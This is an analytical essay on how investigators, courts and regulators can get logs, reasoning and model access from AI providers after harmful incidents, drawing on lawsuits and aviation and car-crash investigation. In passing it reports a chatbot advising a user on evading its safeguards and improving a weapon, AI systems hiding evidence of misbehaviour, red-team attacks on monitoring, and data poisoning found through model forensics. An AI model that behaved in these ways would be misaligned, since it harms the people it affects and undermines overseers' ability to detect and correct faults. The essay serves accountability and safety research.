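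A warrant for a user's account is a good way to find out what the user did, but it is much less likely to reveal why the model answered as it did, because police rarely need training records to prosecute a user for fraud. They are more likely to need those records if the provider is also a suspect. Florida's attorney general announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI alongside the civil one, according to GigaLaw's *Florida Attorney General Issues Subpoenas to OpenAI Over Threats*.

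Federal law also gives American authorities a quick way to stop deletion. Under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law protecting messages that people entrust to service providers, a government body can require a provider to preserve records for 90 days, and for another 90 if it asks again, without a judge's approval. Victims and deployers cannot make these requests, and a chatbot company has to comply only if the Act covers chatbots. That question arose in the most important case so far about harm linked to a deployed chatbot.

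### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She shot her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school, and then killed herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

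After the shooting, OpenAI said its abuse-detection systems had identified her account eight months earlier, in June 2025, and that staff had considered contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). They decided that her messages did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious harm, and banned the account instead. She opened another and continued to use ChatGPT. In the spring, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police.

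OpenAI's decision not to call the police is central to any claim that it was careless. Even if the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT, it would not necessarily have prevented the call, since it allows a provider to disclose messages when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Whether staff should have recognised that danger from what they read is harder to determine. An investigator would need the chats that staff saw, the alerts that led staff to those chats, and their discussion of what to do.

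Survivors, witnesses, victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in California, alleging negligence (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). By autumn 2026 the parties had the chat logs, which the plaintiffs had probably obtained from OpenAI through discovery, and were arguing over whether the public could read them. Some of the contents had also reached the magazine Mother Jones, which reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on getting round its own safeguards, praised a device for ammunition that she had 3D-printed, and suggested improvements to it.

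OpenAI and Altman asked the court to keep the logs sealed, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing RCMP investigation and the Stored Communications Act. There is a reasonable case for caution. People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and a dead user can't object to publication. Releasing evidence early can influence witnesses, and publishing a killer's preparations can help someone copy them.

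Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's sealing request on 3 December. Court records in the United States are normally open, so OpenAI had to give specific and compelling reasons for secrecy, and she found that it had not done so. Neither the RCMP nor the provincial government had asked for the logs to be sealed, and the province opposed sealing them. In more than a month, no person or organisation in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. Much of the material was already public through the press, which made a blanket seal "particularly inappropriate".

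Corley allowed some redactions, which the plaintiffs had requested. Conversations with tactical advice or practical guidance on making explosives or other weapons will stay out of the public file for now, and the parties have 14 days to agree on a narrow proposal for sealing them. She refused to remove possible sexual content involving a minor. ChatGPT's responses to a user who described herself as a minor with mental health problems are central to the lawsuits, and removing them would have hidden some of the most relevant evidence. She ordered the release of the remaining documents on 8 December.

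The argument about the Stored Communications Act could matter most to future investigators. The Act prohibits certain service providers from disclosing the contents of users' messages, and courts have generally found no exception for civil subpoenas. If the Act covers ChatGPT, a victim's family might be unable to obtain a killer's chats from OpenAI without consent from someone entitled to give it. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies. Her finding does not bind other courts, and a provider with better arguments might persuade another judge.

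There are good arguments both for and against applying the Act to chatbot conversations. Congress wrote it for services such as email that carry messages between people. A ChatGPT user is writing to OpenAI's own system, so OpenAI is arguably the recipient, and the Act doesn't stop recipients from disclosing what people send them. But the Act also covers companies that store or process data for the public, which fairly describes a chatbot service. That protection depends partly on whether the company may read the data for purposes other than storing or processing it. A consumer chat that OpenAI may use for training is therefore probably easier to obtain than a business customer's data under a strict contract.

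Winning this argument could also hurt investigators, because if the Act does not cover chatbots, neither does its rule that providers must preserve records at a government's request.

The released logs should help outsiders determine what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar, and when. To explain why the model gave those answers, an expert would also need the model version, its hidden instructions and probably its raw reasoning. OpenAI's records cannot settle whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting, because that depends on what the police would have done.

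### Families with and without the logs

Some families can find out what a chatbot said without the provider's help. After 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, his parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone and quoted them when they sued OpenAI. The company replied that they had quoted selectively, and it filed fuller transcripts under seal. It argued that the complete record showed ChatGPT directing him to seek help more than 100 times.

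The family of someone killed by a user is in a much weaker position. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid delusions about her. The estate's lawyers had excerpts of his chats because Soelberg had posted videos of them online, but they said OpenAI had declined to give them the full history.

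OpenAI's position in the Raine case was that excerpts can mislead, which is a strong argument for giving both sides the complete record. The Adams estate could have made the same argument, though unlike the Raine family, it had no obvious right to the account, which belonged to Adams's son. But a judge can protect the user's privacy by letting only the lawyers read the logs, so the provider does not need to decide alone which conversations matter.

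### Preserving and producing millions of chats

The largest dispute over ChatGPT logs began when The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, because it had trained its models on their articles. The publishers wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced the articles, and they worried that OpenAI was deleting the evidence as users cleared their chats.

In May 2025 Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate output logs it would otherwise have deleted, and rejected its objection within days, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025). The order overrode OpenAI's usual 30-day deletion period for most customers. The duty to preserve new chats ended in September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved for the lawsuit.

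The order shows that a court can stop routine deletion by a major provider. But it came more than a year after the newspaper sued, and it could not recover chats that OpenAI had already deleted. It also made the company keep the conversations of millions of people who had nothing to do with the case, many of whom had deliberately deleted them.

Wang then ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised chats, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported in November. OpenAI (2025) objected in a brief the following month that these were private conversations. The company had argued that more than 99.99% of them were irrelevant. If so, fewer than 2,000 would bear on the case, and the publishers' lawyers would intrude on users' privacy by reading the rest.

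OpenAI's brief also cites an article by the legal scholar Paul Ohm on the failure of anonymisation. Removing a name does little to hide the identity of someone who has told a chatbot about their job, town and illness. Users who expect strangers to read their chats may also stop asking about sensitive subjects.

Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders. According to the National Law Review, he distinguished chats from wiretapped phone calls because ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. The courts also relied on de-identification and on a protective order, which restricts who may see evidence and how they may use it.

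This answer meets only part of the objection. Users chose to send their chats to OpenAI, but not to a newspaper's lawyers. The privacy argument is much stronger here than in an incident investigation, where the relevant records usually come from a few identifiable conversations. If the financial firm's clients sued, for instance, they could ask for their own chats and for records of the steering of other clients on particular dates, with names removed.

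### Trade secrets and internal messages

Providers also worry that competitors could learn from their records. Raw reasoning can help another company train a similar model, training records reveal techniques that were expensive to develop, and a description of how safeguards work may help someone defeat them. None of this can be made secret again once it is published. A protective order reduces but does not eliminate the risk of a leak.

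OpenAI made this kind of argument in the copyright case when it asked to seal parts of a filing that, it said, contained "highly sensitive technological markers" and proprietary information about its technology. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Shield 'Sensitive' Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025) reports that Wang refused. That ruling concerned court filings and would not necessarily require a company to publish its training methods or weights. A court could let an expert inspect those on the provider's premises without taking copies. The expert could still give an opinion in court, although the public would see only part of the basis for it.

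Discovery can also reveal what a company's staff thought at the time. In October 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce emails and Slack messages about its training data and the deletion of a collection of pirated books. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that she rejected most of OpenAI's confidentiality claims because the messages were not legal advice. In the Tumbler Ridge case, similar messages could show why staff did not call the police. But discussions with lawyers are often privileged, so a company that conducts an incident review through its lawyers may be able to withhold some of the most useful analysis. Privilege usually does not cover the facts and logs behind that analysis.

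### Benavides v. Tesla and the missing crash record

A fatal car crash shows what can happen when a company says it does not have the evidence. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, as its driver reached for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

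Within minutes of the crash, the car sent a record of it to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it could not find the record. The plaintiffs' expert recovered data from the car's computer showing that Tesla had received it. Tesla then found the record on its servers. The company denied hiding it deliberately.

The record helped the jury see what Autopilot had detected before the crash. In August 2025 the jurors found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded damages that would require it to pay about $243 million. They put most of the blame on the driver, a reminder that better evidence can also help a company.

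The plaintiffs had a large advantage over most people harmed by a hosted AI model, because they could examine the car. A chatbot user has no device that holds traces of what the provider received. The closest substitute is a deployer's own log, which would make it hard for the provider to deny that the conversations took place, though the provider could still say it had deleted its copies on schedule.

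### Where compulsion runs out

A court can punish a company for destroying evidence once the company should have expected a lawsuit. It may fine the company or, in serious cases, tell the jury to assume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the company. For lost electronic records, US federal courts generally give that instruction only with proof that the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. Ordinary deletion before anyone complained will rarely meet this standard, which is another reason for the firm to send its preservation letter early.

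Clients may never sue if a lawsuit would cost more than they could recover. Suppose one client of the financial firm lost $20,000 and an expert would charge $100,000 to examine the provider's records. Even a client who was certain to win would lose money by suing, unless many clients shared the cost or the court made the other side pay. A contract that requires arbitration can be a further obstacle, since arbitrators usually allow less discovery than courts and their proceedings are often private.

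If the client sues only the firm, the model's provider is not a party to the case. In the United States, the client can still subpoena the provider, but the provider can object within 14 days, and judges protect nonparties more than defendants. The provider may also argue that the Stored Communications Act bars it from releasing the chats. As the customer, the firm could consent to the release of its own account's records, so a settlement could include the firm's promise to request them from the provider.

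Getting evidence across national borders takes longer. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs sued in OpenAI's home state, where courts have clear authority over the company. Someone suing in another country can ask an American federal court for evidence to use there, but the judge may refuse. Foreign police often have to use a slow government-to-government procedure unless their country has an agreement with the United States that lets them ask providers directly. An American subpoena may conflict with a foreign privacy law, and it may have no practical effect on a provider without staff or assets in the United States.

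Even when discovery succeeds, the public may learn little. A protective order may prevent an expert who finds a fault from warning another company that uses the same model. The parties may also settle before a judge or jury reaches any finding. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play fictional characters, agreed to settle several lawsuits over harm to teenagers. One came from the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot. The companies did not disclose the terms. Settlements can bring families money and an end to years of litigation, but outside researchers lose the chance to learn from the evidence.

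People outside a lawsuit can sometimes get its sealed records opened. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement, and in November 2024 the court sealed part of the file. A law clinic at New York University asked the judge to unseal it. According to *Order Unsealing Records* (2025), neither Walters nor OpenAI opposed the request at the hearing in April, and the judge granted it because nobody had shown a harm to privacy that clearly outweighed the public interest. The clinic could request only what was in the court's file, and much of the evidence that parties exchange in discovery is never filed with the court.

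## Proposals for a standard disclosure mechanism

A standard disclosure mechanism would settle, before an incident, who may request evidence from a provider, what they may request, and how soon the provider must supply it. Each of the main proposals covers one part of that procedure, such as what companies should record, how outsiders could examine the model, or which public body should be in charge. Air-crash investigation and crash reporting for self-driving cars are working examples of a complete mechanism.

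### What companies should record and report

Ezell and colleagues divide the evidence about an AI agent into what belongs in every incident report and what the company should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

| Kind of evidence | In the incident report | Kept, and supplied on request |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A redacted version, or only the parts that reveal nothing private | Everything that went into and came out of the model and the product's other components, with time stamps |
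| The system | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, harmless settings such as temperature | Training methods and data, test results, a change log for each version |
| Tools | Name, version, what the tool can do, what it collects about the user | Each action the agent attempted, what the tool returned, its state before and after, any errors |

The other components matter because a product may include filters or a second model that checks the first one's answers. In the financial firm's case, the log of the policy check would show whether the unauthorised transaction passed the check or never reached it. A tool's state can be just as useful. If a shopping agent buys the wrong item, a record of the basket before and after shows whether the agent put it there. Some facts are known only to the user, such as a permission granted in an earlier session, and Ezell and colleagues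 suggest that developers ask users to volunteer these.

These recommendations specify what the company should hand over, but not who counts as an investigator, how fast the company must answer, or what happens if it refuses.

Sidhu and colleagues propose a common report form. The person filing it marks it as initial, follow-up or final, and the body that receives it assigns a number that links the reports in a series. The filer can mark dates and numbers of victims as "known", "estimated" or "unknown". The form has separate fields for what the system visibly did and for suspected causes. The financial firm could therefore file on 14 April, the day it noticed the steering, without knowing the cause.

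Earlier forms differ in how much detail about the cause they collect at the start. The European Commission's form collects a likely cause first and leaves the definitive one to the final report, while the OECD's has detailed causal categories from the outset. The Commission's approach suits hosted models better, because the firm cannot choose sensibly between "data issue" and "model issue" until it has heard from the provider. Sidhu and colleagues found that the Commission does not define an incident's "end date". They define it as the day the system returned to normal, although the firm's clients might still be losing money after that.

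The form requires the model's name and version but has no field for logs, the system prompt or the chain of thought. It would work well as the opening of a request for evidence, but not as a replacement for one.

In separate guidelines, Sidhu and colleagues recommend logs that reveal tampering and record who has opened them. An AI agent might alter a log, just as an employee might. In an October 2026 article listed in its *Updates*, the evaluator METR argues that companies should protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. The same month, METR reported that one of its staff and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. A sensible precaution is to send each log entry immediately to a separate system that the agent cannot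 reach.

### Letting investigators run the model

METR published its proposal for investigating misbehaving agents on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. METR then wants them to look for the cause in training and ask whether the developer's planned fix would address it.

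METR says investigators need complete transcripts and interviews with staff, which the researchers at OpenAI eventually got in large part. Investigators also need to be able to run every model involved, to try to reproduce the behaviour, and to search the training data with a classifier, a model that flags examples resembling the incident. The researchers at OpenAI could do neither. For the most thorough inquiries, METR adds ablation, which means training the model again without the suspect examples to see whether the behaviour disappears.

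An inquiry on this scale could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Few incidents could receive a full inquiry. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, from only four companies. Any disclosure mechanism therefore needs a threshold for opening a full inquiry, which can be much higher than the threshold for preserving evidence.

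Providers have a serious objection to this access, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the whole product and can remove its safeguards. But investigators rarely need a copy if they can work on the developer's premises, as Ezell and colleagues recommend. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) considers the same problem for tests before release. It distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed, and defines three levels, from prompting with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. More access makes testers less likely to miss a danger but increases the security risk.

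An incident examiner would get the least risky form of access that can answer the question. To find out whether a fault recurs, the examiner only needs to send prompts to a frozen copy of the model. To look for a backdoor, the examiner may need to see the model's internal activity, which the provider's own machines can compute and display. The provider can log every query and check what the examiner takes away.

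Even then, competitors can benefit from a model's outputs through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. In written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April, Toner (2026) treats distillation as a real threat to American companies, but argues that they must not use concern for intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information that could help governments and the public understand risks. This distinction is useful for incident inquiries because a few hundred reasoning passages about one incident would be of little use for training a rival model, although unrestricted access to millions might be useful.

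### Who should be in charge

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries on seven points, including who receives reports, whether near misses count, whether reporting is compulsory and whether the reporter stays anonymous. It discusses, for example, whether reports should go to a regulator or to a body that cannot punish anyone.

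American aviation uses both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must report accidents to the authorities, while pilots and others can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them within ten days. An AI engineer who noticed agents breaking out of a test environment might use such a channel when the company had no duty to report. It would be a poor way to get logs, because a body that can't punish anyone usually can't demand records.

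Arnold and Llerena, who criticize the American reporting laws as narrow, want agencies to be able to make rules and investigate. Rulemaking would let officials widen the reporting trigger or add a version record to the form without new legislation. Investigative powers would let them request information the form omits. Public Citizen's open letter *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (July 2026) urged Congress to open its own investigation and to consider statutory safeguards and independent oversight. Action by Congress could matter even to states with their own laws, because one federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override state rules on incident reporting.

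### How air-crash investigators use the manufacturer

Air-crash investigators also depend on the company that designed the aircraft, because it knows the aircraft best. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international aviation, lets that company take part in the inquiry without controlling it. The country where the crash happened leads the inquiry. The countries of the aircraft's designer and manufacturer may each send a representative, who can bring advisers from the company. The lead country should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within 12 months. The inquiry's purpose is to prevent accidents, and the Annex excludes blame and liability from it.

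In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines. The airline must preserve the wreckage, recorders and relevant documents until the NTSB takes custody, and the NTSB can issue subpoenas. The NTSB then invites organisations with useful technical knowledge to become "parties". These usually include the airline, the makers of the aircraft and engines, and the pilots' union. Their engineers join working groups on subjects such as engines or flight recorders, each led by an NTSB investigator. The parties help establish the facts and may propose findings, but the NTSB does the analysis and decides the probable cause. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers, and they may not release information about the inquiry without permission.

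The Alaska Airlines door plug accident showed both the strengths and the limits of this system. In January 2024, the plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and recorded over the event before anyone stopped it. Boeing could not produce a record of the plug's removal at its factory because its workers had not made one. In June, after a Boeing executive discussed the inquiry with reporters, the NTSB cut off the company's access to information from the inquiry. Boeing remained a party and still had to supply its own evidence.

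That sanction would work well for AI. A provider that misused its place in an inquiry would lose access to the other evidence, while the investigators would keep the provider's evidence. Excluding lawyers would also help, since the engineers who understand a training run could speak to examiners without a legal team drafting each answer.

The comparison with air accident investigation fails in several places. Investigators can take charge of an aircraft's wreckage, while a model and its logs sit on the provider's servers. The law also requires flight recorders to capture specified data, and no comparable standard exists for AI agents. Even a perfect recording might explain less, because nobody designs a model's individual weights, so investigators can't check them against a design as engineers can with a broken bolt. An aircraft maker also risks less by disclosing information, because a competitor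 that reads its maintenance records still has to build an aircraft, while one that obtains a model's weights has the finished product.

### What Cruise left out

Crash reporting for automated vehicles has a simpler trigger. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, ordered more than 100 companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving vehicles or vehicles with advanced driver assistance. For driver assistance, a crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The company does not have to decide whether the system was to blame. Under the rules in force in 2023, companies had to report a serious crash within a day of learning about it and send an update on the tenth day. NHTSA extended the one-day deadline to five days in 2025.

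This avoids the main weakness of the American AI laws, under which a company may have to decide whether its model deceived it before it knows whether to report. But the vehicle order lets companies claim confidentiality for three of the fields an outside investigator would most want to read: the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions its designers intended.

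On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first report to NHTSA and its ten-day update both omitted the dragging.

Cruise also showed officials a video of the crash in online meetings. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that staff had meant to rely on the video to show the dragging and had not pointed it out. In some meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and paid $500,000 in a criminal case in which it admitted giving investigators a false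 report.

Officials could correct Cruise's account because the recording survived and they could insist on a copy. If the written report had been the only evidence, the dragging might have stayed out of the official record for much longer. An investigator who watches a provider's engineer scroll through transcripts on a shared screen is in the same position as the officials in those meetings. The files need to reach the investigator's own system, or at least a secure one that the investigator can search without help.

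A car crash is easier to notice than most AI failures, though, because it has a time and a place and usually leaves witnesses. The financial firm's clients might not discover their losses for months, so a 30-second window has no obvious equivalent. A law could instead require a report whenever an AI system recommended or made a transaction that later turned out to involve fraud, whatever the cause. That would cover the firm's case without a dispute about the model's role. It would also cover many cases in which the assistant relied on the same documents that fooled human advisers, so the first report would have to be short.

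Cruise also ran its own taxis and held their logs. When the deployer and the provider are separate companies, the one that knows about the harm may need information from the other to explain it. Whichever company learns of the harm would have to be required to report it and notify the other.

### A worked request for the financial firm

The illustrative request below combines these proposals and applies them to the assistant that steered clients towards a fraudulent product from 1 March and made an unauthorised transaction on 10 April. It assumes that a law has created an independent investigation board modelled on the NTSB, which no country has done for AI. The deadlines and results are invented.

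| Step | What the holder supplies | Holder | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation notice, sent 14 April | Confirmation that deletion has stopped and that the model versions are safe | Provider, and the cloud platform if there is one | Firm and board | 15 April |
| Version record | Every version, hidden instruction, filter and setting in use since 1 March | Provider | Board; the firm gets version names and dates | 17 April |
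| Logs | The provider's logs from 15 March; the firm's logs, tool records and document store | Provider and firm | Board; the firm also gets the provider's logs of its own account | 24 April |
| Reasoning text | Raw chain of thought for the transaction and a sample of client conversations | Provider | Board's examiners only | 28 April |
| Supervised model access | Use of the preserved versions and a search of the fine-tuning data | Provider | Board's examiners, on the provider's premises | Begins by 14 May |
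| Redaction dispute | Draft report on 13 June; proposed cuts by 23 June | Board, then provider | A neutral referee, who rules on the cuts | 3 July |
| Publication | Final report and a list of what is missing | Board | Clients, other deployers and the public | 13 July |

**Preservation.** Even small providers should be able to afford the storage. A conversation of 10,000 tokens takes up about 45 kilobytes, so a million of them take up about 45 gigabytes. Cloud storage commonly costs two cents per gigabyte a month, so keeping them would cost about 90 cents a month. Storing the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would cost about $20 a month. Security and staff time cost far more, especially once examiners arrive. The law could therefore require every provider to preserve evidence but require supervised access only in cases of serious harm, with the board paying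 for its own examiners and computing.

A standard disclosure mechanism would benefit from public money. The Hugging Face researchers used about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided for free, and a small provider could not give that much. According to its own list of publications, METR has raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, partly to investigate AI incidents. Donors will pay for such work, but an evaluator that depends on donations cannot promise to take every case.

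The version record comes next because investigators need it to interpret everything else. If the provider updated the model on 20 March, they must examine the conversations from before and after that date separately. Signed proof of the version would be better than the provider's word, but until such proof exists, requiring the record within three days at least commits the provider to an account before it knows what the logs contain.

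The firm's clients have the strongest interest in privacy. The request covers only the firm's own account, so it does not include any other company's customers. The firm has already seen most of these conversations, and the board can work with codes instead of names, while keeping each client's age and retirement status in case the steering depended on them. Codes do not protect clients completely. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data stripped of names, so the board should read the logs on a closed system and delete its copies after any appeal. It should also compare the provider's logs with the firm's own, using the completeness check that Wijk and colleagues ran at OpenAI.

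Only the examiners would read the reasoning text, which would protect the provider's trade secrets better than a court file would. The law could also bar the examiners from working for a competing developer for a year. If the firm had saved encrypted reasoning blocks, it would send them to the provider, which would decrypt them in front of an examiner.

The examiners now replay 200 client conversations on the fine-tuned model and on the same model before fine-tuning, both with and without the suspicious document. They count how often the assistant steers the client towards the fraudulent product. Neither the firm nor an outside tester could run this test.

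| Invented results, out of 200 conversations each | With the document | Without the document |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 62 | 58 |
| Same model before fine-tuning | 3 | 2 |

Removing the document makes almost no difference, and a gap of four conversations could easily be chance. Removing the fine-tuning nearly eliminates the steering, so the fault entered during fine-tuning. Prompting the finished assistant could not have supported this conclusion as well. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this kind of follow-up investigation "model forensics". A classifier then searches the fine-tuning data and finds a batch of examples that praise the product. To confirm the link, the provider retrains the model without the batch and the examiners repeat the test.

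That last experiment is reasonable for a small fine-tuning set, since repeating the training might take only hours. Repeating the main training run of a frontier model could cost many millions of dollars, and a provider would be right to resist unless the board could show that cheaper tests had failed. The results do not show who added the examples or why, so the board would also need upload records and interviews.

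If the provider refuses to cooperate at any step, the board could fine it, ask a court for an order, or treat the refusal as evidence against it. The weight of that evidence depends on how other providers behave. In the earlier invented calculation, outside probing left the odds of poisoned fine-tuning at 1.2 to 1. Suppose 60% of providers with damaging records refuse, compared with 20% of those with clean records. A refusal is then three times as likely if the records are damaging, which raises the odds to 3.6 to 1, or about 78%. But if providers routinely refuse all requests, a refusal is almost worthless as evidence. Heavy fines for refusal would therefore lead more providers to comply and make the remaining refusals stronger evidence.

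**Redaction.** The provider should be able to comment on the draft, because it may spot errors. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's risk report, the company's feedback led to clearer wording and a better method in places but did not change any conclusions. The board's procedure would not give a provider the veto that Anthropic held over that review.

Suppose the provider asks the board to remove three details: how the provider screens training data, how many poisoned examples there were, and when they arrived. The referee might agree to remove the first, since an attacker could use it, but keep the other two, which reveal no method and show how long the provider missed the fault. A cut can be hard to explain clearly without giving away what it protects, as METR found with some of Anthropic's redactions to its November assessment. A referee who has read the passage can instead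 certify that the cut is justified and state whether the conclusion depends on the removed text.

**Publication and liability.** A provider's lawyers will worry that a candid answer to the board will lose the company a lawsuit, and that worry is growing. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September over the Hugging Face intrusion, seeking an injunction rather than damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". At a Senate hearing the next day, Senator Josh Hawley asked why developers should not simply pay for the damage their systems cause.

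Aviation law offers a compromise. Nobody may use the NTSB's report on the cause of an accident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but the underlying facts remain available to both sides. In the financial firm's case, clients could not present the board's conclusion to a jury, but they could still obtain their own conversations and the poisoned examples, and hire an expert to interpret them. The provider would still be liable for any carelessness, but it could no longer argue that cooperating with a safety inquiry means building the other side's case. Some clients would be worse off than if they could use the report, particularly those who could not afford an expert, so the compromise is worth making only if it brings out more evidence.

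### When nobody holds the logs

The request changes if the firm had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own servers. Supervised access becomes easy, since anyone can download the same file and compare its hash with the firm's copy, provided the firm kept one. The objections about model theft largely disappear. But the developer has no logs to preserve, so the board would have to get prompts, reasoning and settings from the firm. A duty to keep logs would therefore have to apply to the company that runs the model.

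The developer would still have the training records, and the board could send it a shorter request. In the invented example, the board would need to send that request only if the steering had also appeared before fine-tuning. If the firm had done the fine-tuning itself, the poisoned examples would be in its own files.

A fraudster who runs a downloaded model at home will not keep logs for a regulator or respond to a preservation notice. Watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's output, may still help identify the model. Sidhu and colleagues report that NVIDIA says it embeds them in what its models generate. However, someone with the weights can often remove or avoid a watermark. One that survives identifies only the model, so police would have to find the person running it by ordinary means, through payments, internet addresses and seized computers.
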